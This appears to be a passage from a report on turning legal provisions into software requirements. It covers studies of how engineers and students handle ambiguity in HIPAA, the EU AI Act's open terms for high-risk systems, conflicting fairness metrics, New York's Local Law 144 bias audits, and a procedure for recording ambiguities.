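| Engineers can implement it | 104 | 112 | 216 |
| Total | 178 | 121 | 299 |

Students had marked unintended ambiguities in 89% of the "cannot" judgements and 48% of the "can" judgements. They called a paragraph impossible to implement in 42% of cases when they had marked an unintended ambiguity in it, against 7% when they had marked none. Even when they had marked one, they still thought in most cases that engineers could build the software.

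Massey and colleagues had expected such cases to be rare. The students may have been overconfident, or they may have reasonably judged that many of the ambiguities were harmless. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because no student had to choose an interpretation or write a requirement. The data also don't show that ambiguity caused the doubt, since each student did both tasks on the same form and one answer may have influenced the other.

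Two students found nothing ambiguous in paragraph (o), which requires controls that "permit only authorized users" to see health information, but thought that engineers could not implement it. Software alone cannot meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because a nurse can lend a colleague a password.

An earlier study by Massey, Smith, Otto and Antón (2011) tested whether graduate students could tell if a written requirement already meets the law and is ready to build, or needs more refinement. This decision is closer to an engineer's daily work. Here the researchers did compare the students with a consensus of experts, reasoning that accepted rules exist for interpreting law. The students could not make the decision reliably. Massey and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that individuals tend to accept requirements that still need refinement, while groups tend to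 reject requirements that already meet the law.

If that pattern holds in industry, engineers who review requirements together would accept fewer non-compliant ones but reject more compliant ones. Rejecting a compliant requirement is usually the less serious mistake, since unnecessary refinement takes some time, while a non-compliant product can lead to a fine. But a team that rejects too many requirements will also send its lawyer unnecessary questions.

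All these readers were students, and the 2014 study used a single healthcare regulation without the full surrounding text. Studies of working engineers show the job more realistically, but they rely on what people say about their work rather than tests of how well they read.

### What practitioners report

In companies, the people who build software often do not read the law. *Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities When Inferring Requirements From Regulations* (Elahidoost, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) covers four long-running projects, two in banking, one in insurance and one in public services, at itestra, a software company with more than 130 computer scientists. It draws on project documents and 30- to 40-minute interviews with the most senior person on each project. One interviewee said of the law behind the system, "you never get the regulation itself". The client's expert read it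 and sent a specification, which usually quoted some of the legislation as background.

On other projects, itestra's business analysts worked on the interpretation themselves, and in two of the four cases the analyst named this as the biggest challenge. One described the work as interpreting the text and then mapping it "to what we're doing in the system". A team can be certain what a tax rule means and still not know which of its calculations the rule affects, so a complaint about "interpretation" is not always about ambiguity.

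*Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development* (Usman, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar complaint at Ericsson, the telecommunications company. A central unit there writes general compliance requirements for more than 100 products, and each product's teams work out what the requirements mean for their product. The researchers held a three-hour workshop with six people from one large product, then interviewed its test manager and the person who writes the requirements. The participants considered interpretation the hardest part of compliance work, and units sometimes interpreted the same requirement differently.

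The engineers were working from a text that Ericsson's own staff had written for them, not from a statute, and it was still too abstract to build from. Like a legislature, the central unit had to write one text for many products that it could not describe individually. Legal jargon therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and translating a law into engineers' language will not remove the difficulty if the translation is just as general.

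Unclear wording was also only one of the Ericsson participants' complaints. Usman and colleagues list 19 challenges: six concern how requirements are specified, nine the compliance process and four resources. Every participant mentioned a shortage of time and people, since business requirements used up most of the teams' capacity. Their account suggests that a clearer text would have solved only part of their problem, although the list does not show how serious each challenge is and all eight participants worked at one company.

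In a broader study, *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry*, Kempe (2024) interviewed 15 developers, privacy engineers and managers from 13 organisations. Thirteen of them described the release process, the last set of checks before a product goes out, as a way to ensure compliance and catch mistakes. This is late to discover a disagreement about what a provision means, because the team has already built its own reading into the product.

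Kempe's interviewees were more positive about compliance than the other studies might suggest. Developers generally found the checks freeing because they no longer had to worry about whether a system was compliant, though three participants had mixed views. One manager recalled a certification list of about 300 criteria, called it "overkill" and wished for plainer English. Kempe noticed that participants sometimes seemed to be answering a hypothetical regulator, so they may have made their employers' processes sound better than they were. She followed the interviews with an industry survey. She advised firms not to isolate compliance from the rest of software development, and concluded that audits are necessary but need better tools.

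One of her interviews describes a failure caused by an instruction that was clear but wrong. Microsoft had decided to stop accepting simple password logins to its cloud email and to require OAuth 2.0, which uses access tokens. A customer passed this on to its software supplier as an instruction to stop using IMAP, a protocol for retrieving email. The supplier's manager called the instruction "pretty unambiguous". They discovered the mistake only when their software failed in the customer's test environment and the supplier managed to contact Microsoft's architects. This was a vendor's security rule, but a legal duty can be relayed through just as many organizations.

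The newest evidence concerns the EU AI Act, a 2024 law whose detailed duties apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, half from industry and half from universities, and collected 15 survey responses in early 2026. Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented and monitored internal requirements. Seven spent less than ten hours a month mapping and checking legal duties.

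Respondents were uncertain how to interpret the Act's provisions in concrete projects. Lai and colleagues list this as a separate theme from lack of capacity and missing evidence. One respondent's main challenge was finding the capacity to implement the Act under daily delivery pressures. Another struggled to get customers' consent to use their data for testing. Rewording the Act would not fix the lack of capacity, and probably would not make consent easier to get.

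This sample is too small to represent European industry, and the researchers recruited largely through their own networks, reaching people already interested in the subject. They were also exploring demand for AI tools that check requirements against the Act and presented this idea to the interviewees, which could have encouraged them to describe their difficulties as ones a tool could solve.

### A count of 280 papers

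Kosenkov, Elahidoost and colleagues (2024) offer the widest view in *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems*. They searched four databases for papers published from 2017 to 2023 and narrowed 6,914 results to 280. They found at least one challenge named in 255 of these papers and sorted the challenges into 14 categories, with some papers counting towards more than one.

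| Challenge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Abstractness of regulations | 96 |
| Conflict with existing engineering practices | 84 |
| Need for specialist knowledge | 72 |
| Lack of suitable methods | 71 |
| Complexity | 69 |
| Interaction between experts | 58 |
| Cost in time and money | 58 |
| Proving compliance | 55 |
| Putting compliance into effect | 52 |
| Changes in regulations or other surroundings | 37 |
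| Several regulations at once | 35 |
| Changes in the software | 33 |
| Organisational problems | 29 |
| Gaps in regulation | 26 |

Abstractness is the most commonly named challenge, appearing in 38% of the papers that named any. It makes up 96 of the 775 entries in the full list of challenges, or about 12%. Neither percentage measures how much trouble abstractness causes. Most of the papers mentioned challenges only to justify the research or as a side result, so the ranking partly reflects what researchers consider a good reason to write a paper.

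The category also covers more than unclear language. Kosenkov and colleagues count technical standards as regulations, and they treat the complaint that regulations cover staff, processes and strategy as well as technology as one about abstractness. An engineer may well find such a regulation hard to use even when its wording is clear.

### Separating the causes

**Open wording** is the cause closest to ambiguity in the strict sense. When a provision requires "appropriate" measures, even an expert with plenty of time cannot get a single answer from the text. In *Vision for an Artefact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering*, Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2021) criticise methods that try to derive requirements by analysing the words alone. They argue that lawyers interpret a provision for a particular situation, so engineers have to describe the system before anyone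 can say what the law requires of it.

Engineers can misread cross-references even when every word is clear. A reference to another section may bring in a definition, add a condition or create an exception, and an engineer who mistakes an exception for a condition reverses the logic of the requirement. Jeremy Maxwell studied this problem in his doctoral research (2013). Massey and colleagues report his finding that software engineers could not classify such references accurately, which is important evidence because the participants were professionals rather than students. Cross-references also need a different remedy from open wording, because the answer usually exists somewhere in the law and a reader with legal training or a good tool can find it.

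Duties addressed to organisations leave engineers unsure which part, if any, concerns the software. For example, the HIPAA Security Rule clearly requires each organisation to identify the official responsible for its security policies, but no feature of a records system could fulfil that duty. In their 2021 paper, Kosenkov and Unterkalmsteiner's group point out that legal norms rarely target software directly and often address organisations as a whole. Somebody has to divide the duty between the software, the staff and the procedures.

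When legal advice is scarce, engineers remain uncertain about questions that a lawyer could answer quickly. Interviews at itestra gave no sign that outside legal experts or auditors were significantly involved in regular work. Such involvement is also uncommon in research. Of the 280 papers in the mapping study, only 38 (13.6%) discussed involving both software engineers and legal experts in developing, applying or validating a method. That count overstates actual involvement because it includes papers that only mentioned it or planned it for later. It also covers only research projects, and companies may consult lawyers more or less often.

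Changes in the law create work even when the text is precise. One of itestra's banking projects has to follow the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries exchange information about bank accounts for tax purposes. The list of countries is unambiguous, but it changes about once a year, and the team must notice the change, find the affected code and test the system again. The final rules on tax certificates sometimes arrive so late that the team has to guess them in advance. Elahidoost and colleagues also heard that someone might have to explain ten years later why the software made a particular calculation.

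Laws written in general terms need amending less often, so engineers who complain about vague duties and those who complain about constant amendments may want opposite things from lawmakers.

### How much of the difficulty is ambiguity

*A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Ruohonen, 2025) examined 21 papers that defined or characterised legal requirements. Researchers often called these requirements ambiguous or complex and used this to justify a new tool, but Ruohonen found no empirical evidence behind any of these claims. He compared the situation to "folklore turned into facts" and suggested surveying practitioners and measuring the laws themselves, for instance by their readability and number of cross-references.

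His criticism is fair but limited. He reviewed only open-access papers and mainly read the sentences containing the phrase "legal requirement", so he could not rule out better evidence elsewhere. The 2014 study is evidence that readers find many ambiguities and disagree about them, and the Ericsson and itestra studies are evidence that practitioners struggle with interpretation. Evidence is still missing on how much ambiguity contributes compared with other factors.

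The available studies suggest that ambiguity, in the broad engineering sense, is probably the largest single difficulty in turning a provision into a requirement. The Ericsson participants ranked interpretation first, as did two of itestra's four analysts, and abstractness appears in more papers than any other difficulty. Ambiguity also makes some other problems worse, since a vague duty requires more legal advice and makes compliance harder to prove.

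Ambiguous and abstract wording probably causes less than half of the difficulty in compliance work overall. If lawmakers replaced every "reasonable" and "appropriate" with a number, Ericsson's teams would still be short of time, itestra would still receive tax rules late, and the AI Act respondents would still lack data for testing. Practitioners would also still have to work out how a clear rule applies to a complicated system, which is part of what they call interpretation.

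A firmer estimate would need an experiment in which one group of engineers gets an open version of a duty and a comparable group gets a clarified version, with the same time and the same access to a lawyer. Experts would then judge the requirements each group wrote. None of these researchers ran such an experiment. The closest existing figures are the 42% and 7% from the judgements of students, who never had to write a requirement.

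## Why AI makes abstract duties harder to specify

Once a hospital decides that "a predetermined time of inactivity" means ten minutes, a programmer can write that rule and a tester can check it. Developers train a machine-learned model on examples instead of writing such a rule, so its treatment of a new case depends on patterns that they did not choose and often cannot find by reading the code. Even if a team agrees that a recruitment tool must be "accurate" and agrees on what counts as a correct answer, the team must still decide how often the tool must be correct, for which applicants, and how much testing would be enough to show it.

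The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The company that develops such a tool and puts it on the market is its "provider", and an employer that uses it is a "deployer". Articles 9 to 15 set out the detailed duties for high-risk systems and will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. Article 8, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to meet these duties in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A level of accuracy that satisfies the Act one year may therefore fall short a few years later, much as DES stopped being reasonable encryption.

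### The open terms in Articles 9 to 15

Five of the seven articles contain a phrase that the provider has to turn into something measurable. For a tool that ranks CVs, the choices look roughly like this:

| Article | Open words | Metric and threshold | Population and operating conditions | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | How likely and how serious a remaining harm may be | Everyone the tool may harm, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | The provider |
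| 10, data | "Sufficiently representative" | Which traits to compare, and how far the data may differ from reality | Applicants for the jobs and places where employers will use the tool | The provider |
| 13, transparency | "Sufficiently transparent" | How often users must interpret a score correctly | Recruiters with ordinary training and little time | The provider, then the deployer who has to understand the output |
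| 14, human oversight | "Commensurate with the risks" | How many of the tool's mistakes a reviewer must catch | Reviewers with a normal workload | The provider, and the deployer for measures left to it |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | "Appropriate level" | Which errors count, and how many are tolerable | The CVs the tool will meet over its whole life | The provider, who must declare the level |

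Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs, which mostly record the results of these decisions.

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 9 requires measures that bring the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who makes that judgment. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, takes it to be the provider, who may not market the system if it judges the risk unacceptable. So the company selling the tool is the first to decide how many good applicants the tool may wrongly rank too low, although an authority may later disagree.

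The same article comes close to describing an acceptance criterion, but it leaves the provider to choose both the metric and the threshold. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they cannot run the test first and then choose a threshold that the tool passes. Probabilistic thresholds also allow for a learned model failing some of the time.

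Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data but leaves open what the data should represent. Suppose nine in ten applicants for nursing jobs are women. A test set of 200 CVs that mirrors the applicants contains only 20 from men, too few to measure how well a screening tool works for men. Adding CVs from men would improve that measurement but make the set less like the real applicants. The article also requires "appropriate statistical properties" and lets a provider meet the criteria through a combination of data sets, so a team could reasonably keep one set that mirrors the applicants and another that overrepresents men. The team must also account for the setting in which the tool will be used, which matters if it trains the tool on French CVs and sells it in Poland.

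Article 13 is easier to work with because it states a purpose for transparency. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider could test whether recruiters can interpret the output by showing them some scores and asking what they mean. The article also specifies what the instructions must contain, including the level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must give performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

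Oversight is harder to test. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anyone can check that a stop button works. To test whether recruiters resist automation bias, a provider might plant 20 bad rankings among several hundred and count how many the recruiters correct, but the article does not specify how many would be enough. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

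Article 15 requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names specific attacks, including data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. But it gives no figure for accuracy and has the Commission "encourage" the development of benchmarks. A provider can therefore declare that its tool is 80% accurate without knowing whether 80% is lawful.

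*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledged that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, but it left all five phrases in the table unchanged. Within Articles 9 to 15, it amended only Articles 10 and 11.

### How many of the duties concern AI

Much of Articles 9 to 15 would make sense for a lift or a medical pump. To count how much, *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) first splits the text into its smallest numbered units, then splits those wherever a new "shall", "must" or "may" introduces a separate duty or permission. This gives 111 candidate requirements. Removing permissions, statements that impose no duty of their own, and statements about bodies such as the Commission leaves 87.

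Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research practised on 21 of the 87 items, revising the instructions until they agreed well enough, and then sorted all 87 into three categories. Each rater also recorded a confidence level, and more confident answers counted for more in the vote.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
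| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

The 31% figure counts every clause equally, so the duty to print the provider's contact details weighs as much as the duty to reduce risk. The zero for Article 9 is especially easy to misread, because the article requires providers to identify every known and reasonably foreseeable risk, including those specific to AI, but leaves them to work out what those risks are.

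Schnitzer and colleagues derived a list of 40 AI-specific risk sources from the raters' notes, including incomplete data, automation bias and model poisoning. They present it as a minimum. Distribution shift (a change between the training data and the data a model receives in use), model explainability and emergent behaviour (behaviour the developers did not anticipate) are common in general lists of AI risks, but the researchers found none of them explicit in the Act's AI-specific requirements. The boundary between explicit and implicit is debatable. The 40 sources include output that users cannot interpret, which is close to explainability, and the duty in Article 15 to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" is surely relevant to distribution shift.

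The raters agreed far more than the Georgia Tech students did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 across the three categories. They had a detailed codebook and an easier task, since they could sort a duty by type without deciding what it demands. Agreement was lowest on whether a requirement concerned an AI-specific risk (0.61). All four raters worked at the same institution, and no lawyer took part. The analysis predates the Omnibus, which moved the paragraph underlying three of the 40 sources from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

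The process duties also create more mundane uncertainty. Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* that a team working in two- or three-week cycles gets no guidance on whether to keep its Article 9 risk register in its list of planned work or separately. They wrote a 12-item guideline to fill such gaps. Practitioners found it understandable and relevant, but their views on its feasibility depended on how mature their organisations were.

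### Accuracy is a rate, and it moves

A single test can show that a session timeout is broken, but a single badly ranked CV shows very little about a learned model, because any useful model makes some mistakes. A requirement that a model be "accurate" must therefore specify an accuracy rate and a confidence level, because a test covers only a sample of the cases the model will process. If a model handles 95 of 100 test CVs correctly, its true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

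The choice of metric can matter more than the threshold. If 5 in every 100 applicants suit a job, a program that rejects everybody is right 95% of the time but finds none of the suitable applicants. An employer who wants to avoid missing good applicants needs to know what share of them the tool finds.

Even a well-chosen figure describes only the applicants in the test, and later applicants may differ. For example, a tool might be 90% accurate for people with conventional careers and 70% accurate for people changing profession. With nine conventional applicants to every career changer, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. If a local factory closes and career changers come to make up half of the applicants, overall accuracy falls to 80%, even though the software hasn't changed. To comply with a duty of consistent performance, the provider has to decide how large a fall is tolerable,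 how often to check for one, and who will supply the correct answers for the new CVs.

Some systems continue to learn from their own results, which can reinforce their errors. Suppose a recruiter invites the applicants whom the tool ranks highest and later records how well they performed. The tool then retrains on those records, which contain nothing about the people it ranked low. If it underrates career changers, few of them will appear in the records to correct the error, which can persist or grow. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops "as far as possible". That wording doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, but the article does identify the mechanism an engineer should look for.

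### Models with no single purpose

Nearly all these choices depend on the system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single purpose. A software firm can turn such a model into a CV ranker by writing instructions for it, without doing any training itself.

Article 10's requirements are then unclear. The text used to train the language model was not a sample of job applicants, so asking whether it represented them sufficiently makes little sense. For systems that do not use techniques involving the training of models, the article applies its data criteria only to the test data, which would be a workable rule for this firm. But somebody did train the language model, so the exception arguably does not apply.

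The firm also lacks information that only the model's developer has. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. An exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so a two-person company that downloads such a model may struggle to find anyone to sign an agreement.

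A separate rule applies when a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, where relevant, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system in this way. One sentence in the terms of use could remove the duty. Suppliers can also update a hosted model without changing how customers connect to it, which leaves customers with test results for a model they no longer use.

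### Fairness measures can conflict

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take "appropriate" measures against them. It does not specify how to measure bias. Engineers can choose from several measures, and a tool generally cannot satisfy all of them when groups differ in their base rates.

In this example, 50 of the 100 applicants from group A are qualified, as are 20 of the 100 from group B. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the base rates. The table compares three tools that choose whom to invite for interview. The impact ratio is the lower invitation rate divided by the higher one.

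| | Tool 1: equal error rates | Tool 2: equal invitation rates | Tool 3: no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited from A / B | 50 / 32 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 20 |
| Impact ratio | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Qualified applicants who get an invitation, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified applicants who get an invitation, A / B | 20% / 20% | 20% / 37.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Invited applicants who are qualified, A / B | 80% / 50% | 80% / 40% | 100% / 100% |

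Tool 1 treats qualified people alike in both groups, and unqualified people too. Yet an invitation means less for group B, since only half of those invited are qualified. This follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of qualified applicants invited and *f* the share of unqualified applicants invited, then:

share of invited applicants who are qualified = *tp* ÷ (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

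If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless *f* is zero, meaning the tool never invites anyone unqualified. Better engineering can reduce *f* but will rarely make it zero.

Tool 2 invites equally many people from each group. Only 20 people in group B are qualified, so at least 30 of the 50 it invites from that group are unqualified. Tool 3 makes no mistakes but has the worst impact ratio of the three.

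The error-free tool may still be unfair. Somebody had to label the applicants "qualified", perhaps from old performance reviews. If managers used to underrate people from group B, the 20% partly reflects their prejudice, and Tool 3 would reproduce it perfectly. The choice of fairness measure in this case depends on what providers assume their data measure, an assumption that Article 10 requires them to state.

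A provider may also need data on ethnicity or disability to calculate any of these figures. The new Article 4a permits the use of such data for bias detection in high-risk systems only where "strictly necessary" and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice.

### New York City fixes the metric

New York's Local Law 144 took the choice of measure away from employers. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the basic duties, which the department has enforced since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

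Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio. US employment practice has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, deserves investigation, but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the law.

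The law's scope is less definite. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". Under the department's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose one employer gives the score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each, while another gives the same score 30% and the interviews 35% each. The law covers only the first employer, although both use the same software. Many managers never put numbers on these weights, which makes the test even harder to apply. *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers fall outside the law if they make sure human managers play the predominant role, and describes state bills meant to close that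 gap.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, looked at what employers did in the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
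|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool is out of scope, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, so these figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Of the 26 firms that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

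The published audits looked remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests that a low ratio, though lawful under Local Law 144, could help someone suing under federal discrimination law, so a lawyer might prefer to risk a city fine rather than publish. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

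The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The gap may reflect poor checking more than the law's wording, since the Comptroller also criticised inaccurate reviews. Enforcement relies on complaints, and the city received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT firm's summary of the audit.

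The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

### Precision moves the dispute

New York's metric is clearly defined as one selection rate divided by another, and the dispute is about whether the employer's tool is covered. The definite metric probably made that argument more attractive, because it produces a number that an opponent could use in court. Weak enforcement may also explain much of the silence, and no comparable city tried a vague metric with a clear scope. Still, the employers' replies are fairly direct evidence that the pressure shifted to the question of scope.

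Some specific rules in EU law also leave room for dispute. The Omnibus redefined "safety component", a term that helps determine which products contain high-risk AI, because the old definition lacked "the necessary clarity". Software used solely for efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The new definition is clearer, but a company whose software saves energy in a lift may still disagree with a regulator about whether a failure would endanger passengers. Similarly, the rule that two people must check biometric matches leaves room to dispute whether they had the "necessary competence".

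Moving a dispute can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect. The AI Act also has a contestable scope phrase. A system on the list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing" a decision. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception, which will exclude many CV rankers. A provider that relies on it must document its assessment before release, register the system and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. New York employers who decide that their tools are out of scope have no such duty. The EU's phrase is hardly clearer than New York's, but a regulator who disagrees with the provider can at least examine its written reasoning.

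## Marking, classifying and recording ambiguities by hand

The AI Act's duty to document why a system is exempt covers only one of the many questions of meaning that a team settles while building a regulated system. Unless somebody records the other answers, they exist only in how the software behaves. *Modeling, Analyzing and Communicating Regulatory Ambiguity* (Kempe, Semsar and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for keeping such a record, simplified from one that Massey and colleagues proposed in 2017. A reader marks each unclear phrase, fills in six fields about it, arranges the entries and presents them to somebody who can help settle the meaning.

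### From reading to presenting

Kempe and colleagues let readers mark phrases during their first reading. The 2017 paper recommended the safer approach of finishing the text first, so that nobody records an ambiguity that another part of the law clears up. Article 17 of the GDPR, for instance, requires organisations to erase a person's data "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. The phrase alone sets no time limit, but Article 12 gives the organisation one month, extendable by two more, to tell the person what it has done about the request.

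A term's definition can be just as far from the provision that uses it. Commenters on the draft HIPAA Security Rule asked whether "facility" meant a corporate entity or a physical site. CMS answered in the Federal Register (2003) that it meant the premises and buildings, and put the definition in a separate section, §164.304. Someone who reads only the provision on devices and storage media will not see that definition.

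The reader then copies the unclear words exactly. A short phrase is more useful than a whole paragraph because it shows a lawyer where the problem is. Next, the reader records the type of ambiguity, using the six types that the Georgia Tech students used: lexical, syntactic, semantic, vagueness, incompleteness or referential. Kempe and colleagues include the type to make readers explain what is wrong with the phrase, but it can also suggest what to do next. If a provision is incomplete or has a confusing reference, the missing detail may be elsewhere in the law. If a word has two meanings, the reader can list both and ask which one applies. If a word is vague, there are no separate meanings to list, so somebody will have to decide what it covers.

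The notes field is for details the label doesn't capture. The most useful notes probably describe each competing interpretation and what the software would have to do under it.

Severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, records how much the software's design depends on how the ambiguity is resolved. It does not measure how unclear the phrase is or how large a fine might be. Even a very vague phrase should get a 1 if every plausible reading leads to the same design.

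Intentionality is a yes-or-no field. In the 2024 paper, "yes" means that the ambiguity was intentional when written. In her dissertation later that year, Kempe softened this to mean that the ambiguity "may have been" intentional, which is better because readers seldom know whether it was. Adding an "unknown" option would improve the field further.

Implementability is also yes or no. "Yes" means a developer can write a requirement without further clarification, even though the ambiguity remains.

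Once the entries are complete, the reader arranges them to show which ones depend on each other, then presents them to people who did not take part. Kempe and colleagues regard this conversation as the point of the exercise. It goes better with a specific question because, according to the 2017 paper, a lawyer cannot give a definitive interpretation, only an opinion on how a court or regulator would read the text in a particular situation. Instead of asking "What does 'emergency' mean?", the reader could ask a question that a lawyer can answer, such as "May a doctor open the record of an unconscious patient who is not assigned to her, while our systems are working normally?"

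### Why marking comes before resolving

Identifying ambiguities and resolving them take different skills. *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015) reports on 48 participants who identified 373 ambiguities in legal texts. The participants consistently found words and phrases they believed to be ambiguous, but they could not agree on a rationale for classifying them. The researchers concluded that engineers can find the places in a law that need outside expertise. The participants did not necessarily mark the same phrases, though, and the students in the 2014 study agreed very little on which paragraphs were ambiguous. These findings suggest that a team should have several people mark the text and leave resolving the ambiguities to someone else.

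Keeping the tasks apart also makes the work reusable. A list of the unclear phrases in the Security Rule describes the rule, so a company can use it for both a hospital's records system and an insurer's claims system, even if it interprets the phrases differently for each. If the analysts resolve ambiguities as they find them, a change in the law may force them to undo the resolutions or mark the text again.

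For this reason, Massey and colleagues left even prioritisation out of the first pass. The later procedure is less strict, because its severity score depends on the design of a particular product. A team that reuses its list for a second product should keep the phrases and types but score severity and implementability again.

### The emergency access procedure, field by field

HIPAA's emergency access provision, §164.312(a)(2)(ii), is short enough to use as an example for every field. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires organisations to "establish (and implement as needed)" procedures for accessing the electronic patient records they need "during an emergency". The provision is labelled "required", so a hospital cannot substitute another measure.

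Massey and colleagues (2017) found two ambiguities in it. The types and the judgements of intent in the table are theirs. The other values illustrate what a hospital's team might write.

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Captured text | "(and implement as needed)" | "during an emergency" |
| Type | Syntactic | Vagueness |
| Notes | Is a written procedure enough, or must the hospital also put it into operation? | No definition. Only a power failure, or also one unconscious patient whose doctor lacks access? |
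| Severity | 2: the software needs an emergency route either way | 5: the answer decides which emergency features to build |
| Intentional | No | Yes |
| Implementable | Yes | No, until the hospital decides which events count |

The second entry scores 5 because its two readings require different software. For a power failure, the hospital needs a copy of its records that works when the main system is down, perhaps on battery-powered laptops. For the unconscious patient, it needs an override inside the working system, with a log of who used it. Building both would satisfy both readings, but an override that is too easy to use could breach the same section's duty to admit only people with access rights.

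The first entry may be deliberate, though it looks like a drafting accident. Massey and colleagues asked when anyone would establish a procedure and not implement it, and CMS's commentary in the Federal Register suggests an answer. CMS describes a disaster that has knocked out a building's electricity, and advises that procedures for reaching the records "should be established beforehand". A hospital that never has such a disaster will never need to carry out the procedure it established.

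The same phrasing appears in the rule's provision on contingency plans, §164.308(a)(7)(i), as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, so it was probably deliberate. Read this way, it is hardly ambiguous. The team should change "no" to "wording deliberate, one reasonable reading" and add the evidence to the notes.

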